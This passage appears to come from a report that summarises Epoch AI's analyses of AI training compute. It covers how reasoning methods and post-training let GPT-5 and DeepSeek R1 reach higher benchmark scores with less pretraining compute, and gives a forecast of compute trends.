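Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, took the approach further. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, but R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the index. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that equals about five times the training compute. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, which take more compute to produce. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME when it answered directly and 58% when it could reason for up to 64,000 tokens. On FrontierMath it scored 3% either way, so extra reasoning didn't help with problems far beyond the model's ability.

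### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI appears to have chosen better post-training over a larger run for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. At 9 points per tenfold increase, closing that gap with pretraining alone would have taken about 22 times as much compute.

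Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers, which are not OpenAI's actual costs. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new reasoning methods would give equal performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is based on limited data and varies with the test, and DeepSeek's fivefold gain suggests that it may be too high.

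Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply these methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time, the computing for experiments and the post-training data. Testing a new method on a very large model is slow and expensive, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

The saving applies only to the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A developer who repeats an old run with published reasoning methods avoids much of that expense.

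Post-training cannot remain a small share of training compute if developers keep expanding it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and tripling it would then double the total training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.
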